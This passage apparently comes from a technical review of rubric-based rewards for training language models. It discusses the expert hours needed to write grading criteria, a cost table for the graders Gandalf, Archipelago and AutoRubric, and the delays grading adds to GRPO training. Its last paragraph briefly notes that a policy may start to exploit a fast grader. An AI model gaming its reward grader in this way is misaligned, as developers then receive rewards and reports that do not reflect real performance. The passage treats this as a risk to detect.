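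Experts are better able to find such errors, but their time is expensive. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, took about three expert hours to build, including its rubric. At that rate, the 12,519 medical prompts in the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues would take about 37,500 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. A checklist that covers many cases takes less expert time per case. One legal checklist in the benchmark by Ruan and colleagues took more than 10 expert hours but applies to 100 lawsuits. Each lawsuit also needs its own reference text, however.

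It therefore makes sense for experts to review the criteria where a mistake would do the most harm, such as doses, contraindications and emergency advice. They can also define in advance which errors should fail an answer regardless of its other points, as Nagl recommends for legal exams.

Reviewing criteria matters more before training than before an exam. An examiner who finds a mistake in a marking scheme can correct it and mark every script again. A policy trained on a faulty criterion has already learned from the wrong rewards, so the developer may have to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training.

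### Cost and delay

A developer pays for better criteria once per question, but pays for a better grader every time it grades an answer. The dollar figures below are the cost of grading one banking task with Gemini 3 Flash, calculated from the totals Dücker and colleagues report.

| Method | When the cost arises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria from retrieved evidence | Once per question | 6 model calls, 43 seconds |
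| Criteria and task materials from experts | Once per question | About 3 hours for a PLawBench item |
| Gandalf, opens files | Every answer | $0.41 |
| Archipelago, converts files to text | Every answer | $1.95 |
| AutoRubric, reads the transcript | Every answer | $3.37 |

Gandalf was the cheapest of these graders because it checked about 50 criteria in each session and could reuse what it had found, while AutoRubric resent the whole transcript for every criterion. On the calendar and messaging tasks, however, AutoRubric cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf.

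Grading at $0.41 per answer becomes expensive in training. If each step has 128 questions with eight answers each, grading all 1,024 answers costs about $420 per step, or $420,000 over 1,000 steps. That may be acceptable for banking tasks, where producing each answer cost $0.60. It would be harder to justify for short medical answers from a small policy, which cost very little to produce.

Grading can also delay training. Gandalf's sessions on the banking tasks could last up to 29 minutes, and GRPO can't calculate the advantages for a group of answers until it has all their rewards. Looking up the facts for 12,519 questions one at a time, at 43 seconds each, would take about 150 hours, but a developer can run many searches at once before training begins.

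A cheaper arrangement is to put as many facts as possible into the criteria, use a fast grader for the training reward, and periodically check its verdicts with a slower grader, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their reference panel. At Gandalf's price, each check of 300 answers would cost about $120. A check could show that the policy had started to exploit the fast grader, but the developer would still have to correct the reward.
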